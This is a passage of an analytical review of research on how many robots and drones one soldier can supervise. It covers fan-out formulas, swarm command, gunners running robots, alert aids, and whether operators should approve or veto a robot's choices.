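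Later work in the same programme examined how two operators should cooperate when one has an aircraft and the other a ground vehicle. Letting them see each other's pictures improved their coordination and results compared with text messages alone. Letting them also hand over control of their cameras worsened performance and increased their workload. At worst, these teams did no better than teams that had only text. Barnes and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of relating a view from the air to a view from the street. Fairly short training on how the two views correspond improved performance, and it was also associated with higher scores on standard tests of spatial ability.

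So the Florida results do not support a general rule that more sharing is better or that more robots are better. In a later review in *Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles*, group members Fincannon, Jentsch and colleagues (2013) recommend starting with a team of able operators who have distinct roles, and adding vehicles only when they bring capabilities the team lacks and autonomy it can rely on.

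### What operators prefer

Other researchers had US Marines carry out rescue missions in a computer game. The enemy detected the Marines less often when they used robots, but the missions took longer. That trade-off could suit the rescue of a hidden pilot with a broken ankle, but not one who is bleeding and needs help quickly. The Marines' preferences also did not match their performance, so an army may choose the wrong size for its robot crews if it relies on what the crews prefer.

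Chen's group found a similar mismatch in its simulated crew stations. Participants looked for targets with a semi-autonomous ground vehicle, a teleoperated ground vehicle, an uninhabited aircraft, or all three. When they had all three, they mostly relied on one, even though the extra viewpoints should have helped because an overhead camera can see past walls that block a camera in the street. They preferred the aircraft to the semi-autonomous ground vehicle by three to one, but people given only one of these two machines did equally well with either.

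Barnes and colleagues interpret this as people simplifying the demands on their attention. That may have been sensible, given how a second vehicle affected lone operators in the model city. But an army that bought three vehicles for each of these operators would have had the use of only one, with nobody watching the other two. These participants had no other job, whereas Chen's group went on to study a vehicle gunner who had to control a robot as well as do the gunner's job.

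### A rule that adds people

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke start from safety in "The Safe Human-Robot Ratio", a chapter in Barnes and Jentsch's book. They worked from urban search and rescue, where an operator looks through a robot's camera into a collapsed building while teammates and bystanders stand near the machine. Their rule for the size of the crew is

humans = vehicles + payloads + 1.

A payload here is the equipment a vehicle carries to do its job, such as a camera. One robot with one camera therefore needs three people: one to drive, one to study the pictures and a third to look after the safety of the other two. Two such robots need five. Murphy and Burke allow for merging or automating roles, but they first want to know what each person has to see and whether one person can see all of it.

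Many engineers have the opposite goal of reducing the number of humans in the system. Moore, Ivie and colleagues state this as their ultimate aim in *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, though they acknowledge that Murphy and Burke dispute the value of using as few people as possible. The disagreement is partly about what a crew is for. A designer who sees a second person only as someone to remove may not notice that nobody else on the crew was looking up from a screen.

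### Fan-out

The best-known formula for running many robots with few people is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard. In its usual form,

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

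Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of a soldier's attention. While the first robot works, the soldier can attend to three others for 20 seconds each before the first needs help again. The formula gives 60 ÷ 20 + 1, or four robots. Under Murphy and Burke's rule, four robots with a camera each would need nine people.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood described how to measure the quantities in the formula. They tested the formula in simulations with up to 18 robots available. With the most autonomous type of robot, fan-out reached nine in an uncluttered setting but only five in a more cluttered one.

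*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, an Army Research Laboratory review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), collected these results and many others. The table shows how much the number of robots one soldier could control depended on the task.

| Simulated task | Robots per operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites with ground robots | 2, 4 or 8 | Four completed more inspections than two; eight brought no further gain |
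| Searching for victims with ground robots | 4, 8 or 12 | Operators found the most victims with eight |
| Selecting targets for uninhabited aircraft | 4, 6 or 8 | The main task suffered slightly; a secondary monitoring task was much worse with eight |
| Redirecting missiles in flight | Up to 16 | Performance fell beyond 16 |

These numbers come from different tasks, so they are not really competing estimates of one human limit. An operator decides where a missile in flight should go, but has to help a ground robot through every doorway in a damaged building. Going from two inspection robots to four brought a gain, but it also more than doubled the average time a robot spent waiting for its operator. Operators had trouble keeping more than two robots active at once. In the experiment with aircraft, the number of targets affected how hard people felt they were working more than the number of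 aircraft did, so a soldier with two robots in a crowded market may be busier than one with eight in a desert.

### The cost of waiting

The simple formula assumes that the human turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a vehicle's waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong. If each 20-second interaction in the earlier example comes after 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1, or 2.5, which in practice means two robots with some attention to spare.

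The correction is crude because it counts as lost the time one robot waits while the soldier helps another, even though the soldier is not wasting that time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as a more cautious upper limit.

In one test, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for their operator reduced the predicted number that one person could control by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how the automation helped. Inattention was the main cause of the waiting. In the busier scenario, it accounted for 72 per cent of waiting time, when an aircraft needed help and its operator was neither helping it nor doing another task. Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger zone.

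One version of the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators using it became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and their predicted capacity was the lowest of any version. Only three people tried each version, so the ranking is weak evidence. The finding about unnoticed problems is harder to dismiss, because they were the largest source of delay in both quiet and busy scenarios.

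The Army's driving trials suggest that the simple formula can greatly overestimate how many vehicles one soldier can control. The experimental vehicles that Shoemaker described in 2004 drove themselves about 88 per cent of the time. Dividing 88 by the remaining 12 and adding one gives a fan-out of about eight. But Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, a NIST analysis of semi-autonomous driving vehicles, also counted the time an operator needs to understand a vehicle's surroundings before helping it. Scholtz concluded that one operator could feasibly control two vehicles, in both desert and woodland. The two sets of figures may not describe the same runs, but the difference between eight and two is large enough to matter when an army decides how many soldiers to train.

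Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long its operator thinks it can. If the robot in the example could work for 60 seconds but a nervous soldier checked it every 30, the soldier could run 2.5 robots instead of four. A soldier who thought it could manage for two minutes would leave it stuck for one minute. In their experiment, the two most common models also predicted more robots than people could handle. The wider the gap between the robot's ability and the human's estimate, the further the number of robots people actually controlled fell below the possible number.

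### Why combat upsets the arithmetic

All of these formulas use averages, but robots in a fight do not need help at evenly spaced intervals. The four robots in the example may well need attention in turn while they are spread along a quiet street. If someone opens fire and all four stop at once, the fourth waits a minute even if the soldier turns to the first immediately and each still needs only 20 seconds. Under fire, each will probably need more. An enemy who understands this can cause such a backlog deliberately.

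The standard formula also treats the robots as independent and alike. Soldiers usually want robots that work together, with one watching the back of a building while another enters at the front. If the first one fails, the second has a problem too, even though it still works. Some failures also trigger no request for help because the robot can't detect them. One experiment in the 2010 review gave people up to four ground robots and included errors of this kind, in which a robot did what it was supposed to do in a situation where that was wrong. Operators had particular trouble finding and correcting these errors as the demands on their attention grew.

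The formulas also leave out the soldier's other work. In *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, Young and Kott (2016) imagine a platoon that clears a building and leaves three to five small robots and some fixed sensors to guard it. The soldier controlling the robots has moved on with the platoon and is probably still fighting. That soldier's interaction time includes taking cover and getting out the controller.

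Fan-out is still useful to a designer, who can see from it that one soldier will never control many robots if each needs help every 20 seconds, however good the screen is. But there is a danger in using it to decide how many armed robots to give one soldier, because a better robot and a hastier soldier can raise it by the same amount. In the example, doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds raises the fan-out from four to seven, and so does halving the interaction time to 10 seconds. The first change means a better robot, but the second could mean either a better display or a soldier who looks at each picture for half as long before deciding who is in it.

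### From single robots to swarms

One way to get past these limits is to stop supervising robots one at a time. Young and Kott distinguish two styles of command. In "sequencing", the human gives each robot its own task and adjusts the timing between them. With a "playbook", the human picks a prepared plan for the whole group, changes a few settings and tells the group to carry it out. The human can also combine the two by starting a play, then giving one robot a new task when circumstances change. The Army Research Laboratory later tried using a software agent to manage the robots for the operator.

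The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the largest test of the playbook idea in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. It sent mixed swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles through Army training sites built to resemble towns, with more than 100 vehicles in the final exercise. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) uses the exercises to examine whether supervising a swarm would overload the person in charge.

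Julie Adams, who led the workload research at Oregon State University, compared the swarm commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Oregon State University quotes her as saying that the commanders did not drive individual vehicles because "a single human can't do that". The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, they often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time.

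This result is remarkable compared with the model city, where one extra vehicle could halve a person's performance. It is evidence that trained people can direct a very large group if software handles each machine. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in battle, because a few minutes of overload is a long time in a firefight, and the overload is likely to come when the vehicles have met something unexpected and a human decision matters most.

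A ratio of one human to 100 robots is a poor guide to how many people an army would need if it counts only the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work among five roles. The commander set the objectives and made the plan, while an operator commanded the swarm directly, reported intelligence and made tactical recommendations. The other roles were a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and field support staff. This arrangement seems sensible, but it is closer to the crew of a small ship than to a soldier with a tablet.

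Murphy and Burke's rule would require 201 people for 100 vehicles with one camera each, which is absurd for a swarm. The rule is based on somebody looking through every camera. A commander can manage a swarm because they give up doing that.

### Ratios in 2025 and 2026

Civil aviation has a similar staffing problem. In 2025, NASA was paying Aptima to help define safe ratios of operators to drones, with a group of experts from government, industry and universities. They call it the m:N problem, for *m* humans and *N* aircraft. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios*, Samantha Emerson, the project's principal investigator, said the aim was for as few people as possible to safely oversee growing numbers of aircraft. She added that the ratio is "a function of other factors and how they interact".

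The group began by looking for an ideal or minimum number of operators. Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* reports that the group found the right ratio to be more complex than a count of aircraft, and that it worries about operators having too little to do as well as too much. If specialists cannot name one safe number for aircraft that are not under attack, any fixed number for combat is suspect.

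Even a ratio that is right at the start of a mission may not last, since vehicles crash, run out of power or join late. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) studies how changes in the size of a swarm affect the person running it.

### What is left for the human to decide

A soldier controlling one or two vehicles can still look at a figure by the road and decide what it is holding, but a soldier controlling several increasingly chooses between things the software has already found. How well this works depends partly on what happens when the soldier does nothing.

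One experiment in the 2010 review gave operators one, two or four simulated aircraft. Under management by consent, they hit more targets per missile and had better situation awareness than under management by exception or manual control. They also worked harder, because they kept double-checking the automation when it was right only 95 per cent of the time. Under all three arrangements, situation awareness fell as the number of aircraft rose. A follow-up study found no significant advantage for consent, so the evidence for it is at best suggestive.

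In the version of management by exception that Cummings and Mitchell tested, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves once they met the simulation's rules of engagement, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. Waiting reduced the operator's capacity least under this arrangement. But Chen and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by the same pair, again with four aircraft, in which operators using management by exception destroyed more targets by mistake than operators with less automation. They perceived and understood the current situation better than the others did, but they had become complacent about using the veto and let wrong attacks go ahead.

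One person can supervise only a limited number of uninhabited aircraft, even if their only job is to authorise the release of weapons against targets the aircraft have identified. The review describes a model of this task by a researcher named Miller. At the density of targets that planners expected, the operator became overloaded at 13 aircraft. This number comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and an operator who also had to plan routes and answer a radio would probably be overloaded by fewer.

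A hundred vehicles would be far beyond that. If each needed one decision every ten minutes, the commander would have to make ten a minute, with six seconds for each. Nobody can check in six seconds whether a man on a roof is holding a rifle, let alone who is in the rooms below. The commander of an armed swarm would therefore have to decide most things before the vehicles set off: which play to run, in which streets, and what the vehicles may do there without further approval. Van Diggelen and colleagues would call this prior control. An army that wants a human to judge each target instead can add people, but it would then need more than one person for every hundred vehicles.

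## The vehicle gunner who also runs a robot: attention and false alarms

The planners of Future Combat Systems wanted more machines in the field and fewer soldiers, so some soldiers would have two jobs. The Mounted Combat System, the planned successor to the tank, would have a crew of three: a commander, a driver and a gunner. Each platoon of these vehicles would have an armed robot but no dedicated operator for it.

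In 2005 an Army researcher named Mitchell used a computer model of the crew's workload and found that the gunner was overloaded least often. This made the gunner the best candidate to run the robot, though not a very good one. The simulated gunner sometimes stopped looking for nearby threats in order to deal with the robot, and stayed overloaded while teleoperating it. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) warns that failing to look for threats could be catastrophic in a real operation. Chen's group ran three simulator experiments to see how real people would cope.

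### Two screens and one gunner

*The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (Joyner, 2006) gives the full results of the initial experiment. Twenty students at the University of Central Florida each used two screens. One showed the view from a crewed vehicle moving along a route of about four kilometres with ten enemy and ten neutral targets. The student's main job was to turn this view through 360 degrees, shoot the enemies and call out the neutral targets. The other screen was for a robot elsewhere. About every 33 seconds, a recorded voice asked a question, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot, to imitate talk among the crew.

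Each student worked under four conditions. The baseline had no robot. In the watching condition, the robot drove itself along a fixed route, and the student only had to follow its video and report any targets. In the waypoint condition, the robot also drove itself but stopped at set points to scan its surroundings. The student then had to examine still pictures, mark targets on a map and send a report. Under teleoperation, the student had to find and report targets while driving the robot with a joystick.

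| Robot task | Nearby targets found (of 20) | People found through the robot | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | – | 22.4 |
| Watching | 12.2 | 63% | 29.1 |
| Waypoints | 10.0 | 52% | 35.5 |
| Teleoperation | 9.3 | 62% | 43.0 |

When teleoperating the robot, the students found an average of 4.3 fewer nearby targets than they did without a robot, a drop of 31 per cent. The average drop was about twice the standard deviation of the individual drops, so almost everyone probably did worse. When watching the robot, they found only 1.4 fewer targets on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. That drop fell just short of statistical significance, and some students may not have done worse at all.

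Barnes and colleagues describe the decline as nearly linear in the difficulty of the robot task. That description fits the workload ratings, which rose by about seven points at each step, better than it fits the target counts. The students lost 1.4 targets at the first step, 2.2 at the next and 0.7 at the last. The largest loss came when they had to act on the robot's pictures instead of just watching them, and having to drive the robot as well added fairly little to the loss.

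Performance on the robot task suffered too. Students who were also acting as gunners got the robot through an average of between four and five of its six checkpoints. Students who ran only the robot completed an average of 5.4 checkpoints in the waypoint condition and all six under teleoperation.

Barnes and colleagues also report that students with both jobs found more of the robot's targets under teleoperation than under waypoint control. Joyner's results suggest why. Along the road, students found 52 per cent of the targets when they drove the robot and 35 per cent when it drove itself. The gap was much smaller at the stops, where the waypoint robot's software pointed out possible targets. Joyner thinks students with the waypoint robot paid little attention to the road and waited for the software to alert them.

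The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the evidence for the gunner's losses. For human targets, a difference as large as that between 62 and 52 per cent would arise by chance about eight times in a hundred, and teleoperation did no better than watching. Joyner reports a significant difference along the road, but the mean and standard error in Joyner's table give a t value of about 1.85, not the 2.83 shown, and 1.85 falls just short of significance with 18 pairs of scores. A combined analysis of the road and the stops did favour teleoperation.

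Even if the gain is real, the trade-off is bad for the crew, who are in the vehicle the gunner is supposed to protect. Barnes and colleagues call the loss "unacceptable".

### Cues from a vibrating belt

Both of the gunner's main jobs depended on sight, so Chen's group tried using touch for alerts. Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes an experiment in which 20 students wore an elastic belt with eight small vibrators spaced evenly around the waist. When simulated recognition software detected an enemy near the vehicle, the vibrator on that side buzzed for 0.3 seconds. An enemy directly behind produced a buzz on the spine. If the student turned the view right, the buzz moved round the right side of the body, and by the time it reached the navel, the enemy was on the screen.

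The students worked without cues, with the belt alone, and with the belt plus an on-screen icon showing the same direction. They did each once with a waypoint robot and once with a teleoperated one. Barnes and colleagues report that both forms of cueing raised correct identifications near the vehicle from 52 to 84 per cent, or about three more of the ten enemies in each run. This is a very large effect. Chen's test result implies that cueing accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in scores left after setting aside stable differences between students (a measure called partial eta squared).

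The students also found more targets through the teleoperated robot and did better on the spoken questions. Chen attributes these gains to the belt, which signaled when to look at the gunner's screen, so the students no longer had to keep searching it. No condition used the icon alone, so the experiment shows that accurate cues help but not that tactile cues work better than visual ones.

Barnes and colleagues report that the terrain in the Army's Humvee tests did not limit people's speed or accuracy with vibration cues. This is reassuring, because a soldier might not notice a buzz in a vehicle bouncing over rough ground. Participants also rated vibration and sound together as less work than either alone.

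However, the belt buzzed only for enemies, and it made the students worse at noticing civilians. They reported 45 per cent of the civilians without the cues but only 28 per cent with them. In a run with ten enemies and ten civilians, that means finding three more enemies and overlooking nearly two more civilians. A gunner who makes the final decision needs to know about both, because a family nearby may be the reason not to fire.

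The cues were also unrealistically good, detecting every enemy and never pointing at a civilian. A student could have shot at every target the belt indicated without hitting the wrong person. The experiment therefore measured how well people find a target that software has correctly identified, but not whether they would hold fire when the software was wrong.

### False alarms and misses

The designer of a recognition aid has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. A low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces misses. Chen and Terrence compared the two kinds of error in an experiment with 24 students, half using an aid prone to false alarms and half using one prone to misses. Both aids were right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60 per cent.

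| Aid | Enemy, alert | Enemy, no alert | No enemy, alert | No enemy, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Prone to misses | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

A student who checked every alert from the false-alarm-prone aid would find every enemy, but eight of those checks would turn up nothing. With the miss-prone aid, a student could trust the two alerts but still had to search without its help, because an enemy was present in eight of the 18 cases where it gave no alert.

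Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. Some earlier experiments with simulated aircraft found that false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance, as one would expect. Others found that false alarms reduced both, because people stopped trusting the system altogether. Chen and Terrence suspected that differences between people might explain the conflicting results.

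Chen and Terrence gave the students a 21-item questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus and to switch between tasks. One item asked how easy it was to alternate between two tasks. The score reflects what people believe about their attention, so Barnes and colleagues interpret it as a measure of confidence. Chen and Terrence split the students into higher- and lower-scoring groups. The results for nearby enemies, averaged over the three robot tasks, were as follows.

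| Confidence in own attention | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 73% found | 50% found |
| Higher | 60% found | 62% found |

Less confident students did well with the false-alarm-prone aid because they followed its alerts. With the miss-prone aid, they seem to have assumed that no alert meant no enemy nearby, and their results worsened as the robot task became harder. They found 60 per cent of nearby enemies while watching the robot, 49 per cent with waypoints and 40 per cent while teleoperating it. More confident students with the same aid found between 60 and 64 per cent whatever the robot task, presumably because they kept looking for enemies themselves.

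The confident students had more trouble with the aid that gave false alarms. It never missed an enemy, so someone who followed every alert should have found close to 84 per cent, the figure from the belt experiment. The confident students found only 60 per cent, which suggests that they were ignoring many of the alerts. Barnes and colleagues call this disuse. They use the term misuse for the less confident students' trust in the aid that tended to miss enemies.

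Barnes and colleagues describe the pattern as an X, with each group doing better with the aid that suited it. This fits the robot task better, where confident students found more targets with the miss-prone aid and less confident students found more with the other. It oversimplifies the results for nearby enemies, where confident students did about equally well with either aid, as Chen's own later account acknowledges.

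The groups were also very small. Chen and Terrence divided the students by spatial ability as well, which left two of the eight groups with one person each. One of these two students found every enemy in all three runs. Without that student, the less confident group's score with the false-alarm-prone aid drops from 73 to 66 per cent. Chen and Terrence also report a statistically significant interaction of the same kind for civilians, but their F value of 3.6 is below the 4.5 needed for significance in an experiment of this size. The results for nearby enemies and for the robot's targets do pass the test. The crossover is plausible but needs a much larger experiment.

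If this result held up, an army could not find the gunners who trusted an aid too much by asking them, because the two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted it.

Half the cases in this experiment involved an enemy, but a real patrol may pass hundreds of people and objects for every fighter. Suppose one case in a hundred is a fighter, and an aid detects every fighter but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. About five out of six alerts will be false. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2008, when Chen and Terrence deliberately chose a low reliability, but designers still have to set an alert threshold and fighters are still rare. Better software would make the belt experiment more relevant, because students there overlooked civilians even though the aid made no mistakes.

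### Automation that responds to overload

Adaptive automation takes over a task only when the operator shows signs of overload. The signal might be an event in the battle, a physiological measurement, a model's prediction or a drop in the operator's performance. This approach is meant to reduce the workload without making the operator complacent.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used performance as the signal. Sixteen young adults supervised an aircraft and a ground robot in five-minute simulated missions. They identified targets that the aircraft had detected, told the ground robot what to do when it stopped, and answered radio calls meant for them. They also pressed the space bar whenever an icon moved on the map, a task the researchers used to detect overload.

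People are bad at noticing such changes. In a preliminary experiment, also with 16 people, participants noticed 35 per cent of the moves while working with the aircraft, but only 13 per cent when the ground robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing. A supervisor can evidently miss a unit changing position on the map because a robot needs help.

In the main experiment, the researchers compared three arrangements. In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. With static automation, software took over identifying the aircraft's targets halfway through every mission. With adaptive automation, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four changes on the map.

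Both kinds of automation improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload. The choice among the three arrangements accounted for about 60 per cent of the relevant variation in change detection, by the same measure as in the belt experiment. Adaptive automation improved change detection and reduced workload more than static automation did.

Barnes and colleagues attribute this advantage to adaptive automation keeping the operator in the loop, while constant automation encourages inattention. But participants in the adaptive condition almost always had the software's help. When the radio task was hard, all 16 fell below the threshold, so they all received the same help at the same moment as under static automation. When it was easy, three participants worked without the software on their first mission and one on the second, and excluding them did not change the results.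 The advantage therefore cannot have come from leaving capable operators to work without help.

A 2013 experiment with several simulated aircraft gives another reason to doubt that the signal matters much. Researchers changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another, and the two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

Constant help can still have drawbacks. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers* (2018) reports a maritime control experiment in which support for noticing changes unexpectedly increased the workload of operators who had not been interrupted. This fits the idea of giving help only when people need it, but does not show that software can detect when they do.

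There is much stronger evidence that relieving an overloaded operator of a task helps than that an automatic trigger works better than a fixed schedule. The choice of task also matters. Parasuraman and colleagues automated target identification, which makes sense in a reconnaissance mission. With an armed vehicle, the human would then have to approve attacks on targets that software had identified, just when they were measurably falling behind.

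### Selection, training and crew size

The three gunner experiments had 64 participants in total, all students, and they support some conclusions much better than others. In both experiments that compared watching a robot with running one, participants found fewer nearby threats when the robot task was demanding. Participants with better spatial ability were better gunners in all three experiments. The difference between confident and less confident operators appeared in only one, although Chen studied false alarms again in later work on RoboLeader, software that helps a soldier manage several robots.

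Chen recommends considering spatial ability when choosing soldiers for the combined job. The tests are easy to give; one takes three minutes and asks whether pairs of drawings show the same cube in different positions. But selection cannot make up for the targets a gunner misses while running a robot, so an army would do better to give the gunner only one job. In Joyner's experiment, students with high scores on a test of spatial orientation found 10.4 nearby targets while teleoperating a robot, fewer than the 12.2 found by low-scoring students who had no robot to run.

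A good aid can reduce the need to select gunners for spatial ability, but only while it works. In the belt experiment, when students had cues, those with lower spatial ability found about as many targets through the teleoperated robot as the others did, but without cues they found fewer. If an army chose its gunners on the assumption that the belt would always work, those with lower spatial ability could find fewer targets than the others when it failed.

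The attention questionnaire is a poor basis for selecting gunners, because neither group did better with both aids. It might help to match aids to people, for example by setting a lower alert threshold for gunners who tend to assume that no alert means no threat. Barnes and colleagues favour this kind of tailoring, but an experiment with 12 people per aid is too small to justify building it into a weapon system.

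Chen and Terrence recommend teaching operators what an aid can and cannot do. That is sensible but probably not enough, since the students in their experiment knew the cues were unreliable and many still used them badly. Practice with an aid that fails in realistic ways might work better, but the gunner experiments did not test this because everyone in each experiment received the same training.

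Joyner suggests that in dangerous situations the gunner should only have to watch the robot, and that another crew member should take control of it when the gunner is busy. The results support limiting the gunner's role, because watching the robot caused gunners to miss far fewer nearby targets than running it did. But a robot that gets stuck or finds something suspicious needs more than watching. Handing it over is also difficult. In Mitchell's model, the gunner was the best choice to run the robot because the commander and the driver had even less time to spare, and an attack on the vehicle would keep all three busy at once.

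The other solution is to add people. A later Army test bed at Fort Benning, Georgia, paired a crewed vehicle with an armed robotic one. It had separate displays for a commander, a robot operator and a gunner for the robot's weapon. Murphy and Burke's rule would also require three people.

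## When a soldier should overrule the robot: the pedestrian-safety experiments

The gunners in the simulator failed as supervisors mostly because they were looking elsewhere. A supervisor can also fail by looking carefully at the robot's choice and wrongly disagreeing with it. Two University of Central Florida experiments on robots moving among civilians suggest that such mistakes can cancel out much of the benefit of human control.

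*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises both experiments in under two pages. The original accounts were a poster and a contract report. The summary omits the number of participants in each experiment and any significance tests for the first, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

### One task in three parts

The first experiment again took place in a model Iraqi city. When something appeared ahead of the robot, the robot or its operator had to notice it, stop, identify it, and choose a response under the rules of engagement (a command's orders on when and how its troops may use force). The researchers wrote their own rules and gave them to participants before each session. They compared three ways of dividing the work.

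| Condition | Detect and stop | Identify | Choose the response | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Human | Human | Human | 37% |
| Shared | Machine | Human | Machine | 58% |
| Autonomous | Machine | Machine, but human may override | Machine, but human may override | 67% |

Operators in the manual condition failed at the first step nearly two-thirds of the time. Barnes and colleagues conclude that even imperfect automation is safer than relying on the operator alone to spot the unexpected. That seems right, but the machine still failed at least a third of the time, which is a high failure rate if some of the objects are people.

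The gap between 58 and 67 per cent is odd, because in both conditions the machine did the detecting and the operator could not override that step. The gap may be due to chance, in which case other nine-point differences in the experiment may not mean much. The gap between the manual condition and the other two is much larger.

Shared control did better than either alternative on the two later steps combined, except when the operator's workload was high. The Florida researchers call the human's part "perception by proxy" because the human interprets the object for the robot. It was best to let the machine choose the correct response under the rules, and letting operators override it could make things worse.

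In the experiment, people helped most in the middle of the task and least at the end, where the consequences are. This fits poorly with the Army Research Laboratory's 2017 report, in which Barnes and colleagues write that filtering information is a good candidate for automation, but that selecting an action with important consequences usually needs human oversight. People probably helped least at the end because the last step was close to looking up an answer. Once the operator had identified the object, the written rules determined the response, and software doesn't forget a rule or misread it under pressure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about choices that the rules leave open.

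The exception for high workload may matter more in the field than in the laboratory, because a soldier who must also fire a weapon or protect a patrol will often be overloaded.

### A school bus in Austin

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, and a remote worker in Michigan divided the work in almost the same way as in the shared condition. The car stopped for a school bus and sent the worker a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

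The machine had detected the bus and stopped. The human who was there to identify the bus misidentified it, although people had done this step well in the model city.

Waymo's software needed checking, even though this particular check removed a correct decision. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, and that Waymo had recalled its self-driving vehicles in December. The problem continued after the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that US regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

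### Consent and exception among pedestrians

The second Florida experiment moved to a computer simulation, which gave the researchers closer control over the robot's speed and when pedestrians crossed its path. Each simulated mission had a cover story that determined the rules of engagement. If intelligence suggested a dangerous situation, for instance, the correct response could be to continue rather than stop.

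The researchers compared full autonomy, management by exception and management by consent. In the consent condition, the robot always stopped, suggested a response and waited for the operator. They also set the robot to choose correctly either 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

Management by exception produced significantly more correct responses overall than the other two. Operators overrode enough of the 60 per cent robot's bad choices to do better than it did alone, and they did only slightly worse than the 90 per cent robot alone. Management by consent came last overall, behind full autonomy. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to second-guessing, since operators who had to approve every choice were more inclined to change correct ones.

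Operators had the same power to change the robot's choice under consent and exception, but the two differed in what operators had to do when they were unsure. Under exception, an operator with a mild doubt did not have to respond, because the robot would carry on anyway. Under consent, the robot stayed stopped in the road until the operator responded, so the operator had to decide whether to act on the doubt. If the robot is right nine times in ten, most doubts about its choices are mistaken.

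That account is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the consent robot also differed in always stopping first. The pause itself may have given operators time to talk themselves out of a good suggestion, even without a request for their approval. Performance also meant carrying out the correct response, so a robot would get no credit for stopping safely if its operator hesitated and then chose wrongly.

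Earlier experiments with several simulated aircraft point the other way. In one, requiring the operator's consent worked slightly better. In another, operators with a veto grew complacent and let wrong attacks go ahead. The two sets of results are compatible if a veto works only while the operator is paying attention. An operator can probably do that when watching one robot among pedestrians, but an operator with four aircraft may not notice an attack that should be vetoed.

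The 2013 overview concludes that systems in which humans and machines shared decisions but the human kept authority were superior to both full autonomy and manual control. This is true of the exception condition but not of the consent condition, which gave the human just as much authority and did worse overall than full autonomy.

### Trust ratings and performance

In a questionnaire, operators reported trusting management by consent more than full autonomy, yet they performed worse with it. Barnes and colleagues call trust, as measured this way, a poor predictor of performance.

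People like a machine that asks before it acts, and the asking feels like a safeguard. But a rating of this kind mostly reflects how comfortable the operator is, and the operators had no reason to be uncomfortable about mistakes they didn't know they were making. An army that bought whichever arrangement its soldiers trusted most in a trial could easily end up with the worst one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a similar result for general attitudes to AI. Its larger experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Neither trust in AI nor background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice from an algorithm.

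This makes soldiers' statements about machines hard to interpret. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly. These statements are good evidence of what people think of such advice, but weaker evidence of how they would use it when rushed.

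Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that participants who considered a robot adviser intelligent were more likely to change their minds when it disagreed. However, they rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent because they had already followed its advice.

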